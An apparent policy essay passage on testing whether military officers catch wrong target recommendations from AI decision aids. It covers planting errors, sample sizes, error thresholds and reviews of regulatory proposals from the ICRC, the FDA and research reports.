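Airports have long used a similar method. X-ray machines insert fake images of weapons or bombs into scans of real bags, record whether the screener reports them, and then show that they were fake. Armed forces could do this in exercises or with recorded video, but not safely during real operations, because a false target might reach a weapon crew before anyone withdrew it.

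The FDA is moving slightly in this direction. Digital Health Insights reports that the FDA's August paper raises the possibility of judging "the combined performance of the clinician and device working together". Innolitics reproduces the list of possible test elements, which includes automation bias under communication. But the FDA has not proposed a minimum catch rate.

The test must record how often officers reject real launchers as well as how often they catch errors, because an officer who rejects every target would have a perfect catch rate but be useless. It also needs a comparison group of officers who watch the same video without the program's advice. If 30% of them also mistake the truck for a launcher, the program did not cause those mistakes, and clearer video would help more than a new display.

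#### How many officers a test needs

For a margin of error *m* at 95% confidence, the number of planted errors is roughly

*n* = 1.96² × *c*(1 − *c*) ÷ *m*².

This formula assumes that every answer is independent. But some officers catch more errors than others, so five answers from one officer provide less information than one answer from each of five officers. An evaluator can correct for this by multiplying *n* by 1 + (*k* − 1)*r*, where *k* is the number of errors each officer sees and *r* is the correlation between answers from the same officer. The table assumes a catch rate of 70%, five errors per officer and a correlation of 0.2, which makes the multiplier 1.8.

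| Margin of error | Planted errors if answers are independent | Officers needed after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 81 | 30 |
| ±5 points | 323 | 117 |
| ±3 points | 897 | 323 |

Under these assumptions, an exercise with 20 officers and 100 planted errors would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. That is enough to detect a very low catch rate, such as 20%, but not a small difference between two displays. To detect a difference between catch rates of 60% and 70% with 80% power, an evaluator would need roughly 130 officers per display. A test of that size could show whether officers are better at rejecting a wrong first option when the display lists two others below it.

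The errors also need to vary. If all 117 officers see the same five, the test gives a precise catch rate for those five and little information about others. An evaluator could prepare several dozen errors, covering misidentified vehicles, old images, duplicated reports and enemy deception, and draw five at random for each officer.

The share of wrong recommendations also matters, because officers who find an error in every fourth recommendation will become suspicious and catch a larger share of the errors than they would in the field. If only one recommendation in 50 is wrong, an officer has to judge 250 to encounter five errors, which takes about 21 hours at five minutes each. Airports spread their tests over months of normal work, and a force could spread planted errors over a year of training.

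#### What score should be enough?

The number of wrong recommendations that get through depends on both the software and its users. If *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, and *c* is the share of those that users catch, then the share of all recommendations that are wrong and get through is *e*(1 − *c*).

| Program | Wrong recommendations | Catch rate | Wrong and accepted, per 1,000 recommendations |
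|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 90% | 10 |
| B | 2% | 50% | 10 |
| C | 2% | 90% | 2 |

Programs A and B let through the same number of errors, although the officers using B miss half of the errors they should catch. A rule that set only a minimum catch rate would favor A over B for no good reason. A limit on the number of errors that get through would treat the two equally. It would also allow for people's tendency to check less as software improves. But B's safety depends almost entirely on its accuracy, so it would fall faster if an enemy learned to deceive the software. A cautious rule would limit both the number of errors that get through and the share that users miss.

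Developers and units could cheat on the test by planting obvious errors, warning the participants, or sending only their best officers. To prevent this, an evaluator outside the command that wants the software would have to choose the errors and participants, and keep the errors secret. The Pentagon's operational test office is the closest American candidate, if it keeps enough of its budget. The evaluator would also have to repeat the test after major updates, since a new model may make different mistakes and produce more persuasive explanations for them.

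### Proposals for military decision aids

Most recent proposals for military decision aids concern the process around the software more than the form of its advice. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, told the UN Secretary-General in an April 2025 submission on military AI that decision-support software should help the people who have to apply that law and should not replace their judgment.

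The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Listing more options doesn't help the officer do this. Unlike a second drug on a physician's list, which is another treatment for the same patient, a second vehicle on the officer's list is a different target, and it provides no evidence about whether the first is a launcher. To verify the first, the officer needs another source of information about it, such as a second sensor or a report from someone who has seen it up close.

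The word "feasible" weakens the ICRC's approach, because a unit that gives its officers five minutes can say that nothing more was feasible in that time, even though it set the limit itself. The ICRC has no power to enforce its approach, so commanders and military lawyers would have to apply it.

*AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025), a report from a Georgetown University research center, emphasizes a clearly defined scope for each system, data quality, and user training. Scope would matter for the launcher program if its developer had trained it on desert footage and a unit then used it near a pipe factory. A count of options would not reveal this mismatch, and neither would a risk grid that rated the program once, before the unit moved. A developer could evade a limit on scope by describing the scope very broadly, and a commander could waive the limit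 in an emergency. The units that use the software would be mainly responsible for enforcing the limit, because they know where they are.

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* comes closest to a grading rule by proposing extra oversight of advice about lethal force. The launcher program would get this oversight whether it showed one vehicle or three. A company might try to avoid the oversight by splitting the program into a detector, a ranking tool and a map, and claiming that none of them gives advice about lethal force. To prevent this, a reviewer would have to assess the parts together, whereas the FDA assesses each function separately.

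Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose a readable record of the software's reasoning. After a strike on the pipe truck, this record could show which features had led the software to rank the truck first. The developer could then correct the model, and investigators could see whether the officer had opened the video. The record helps only after someone has found out that the target was a truck, so the force would also need a way for survivors, journalists or its own troops to report suspected mistakes.
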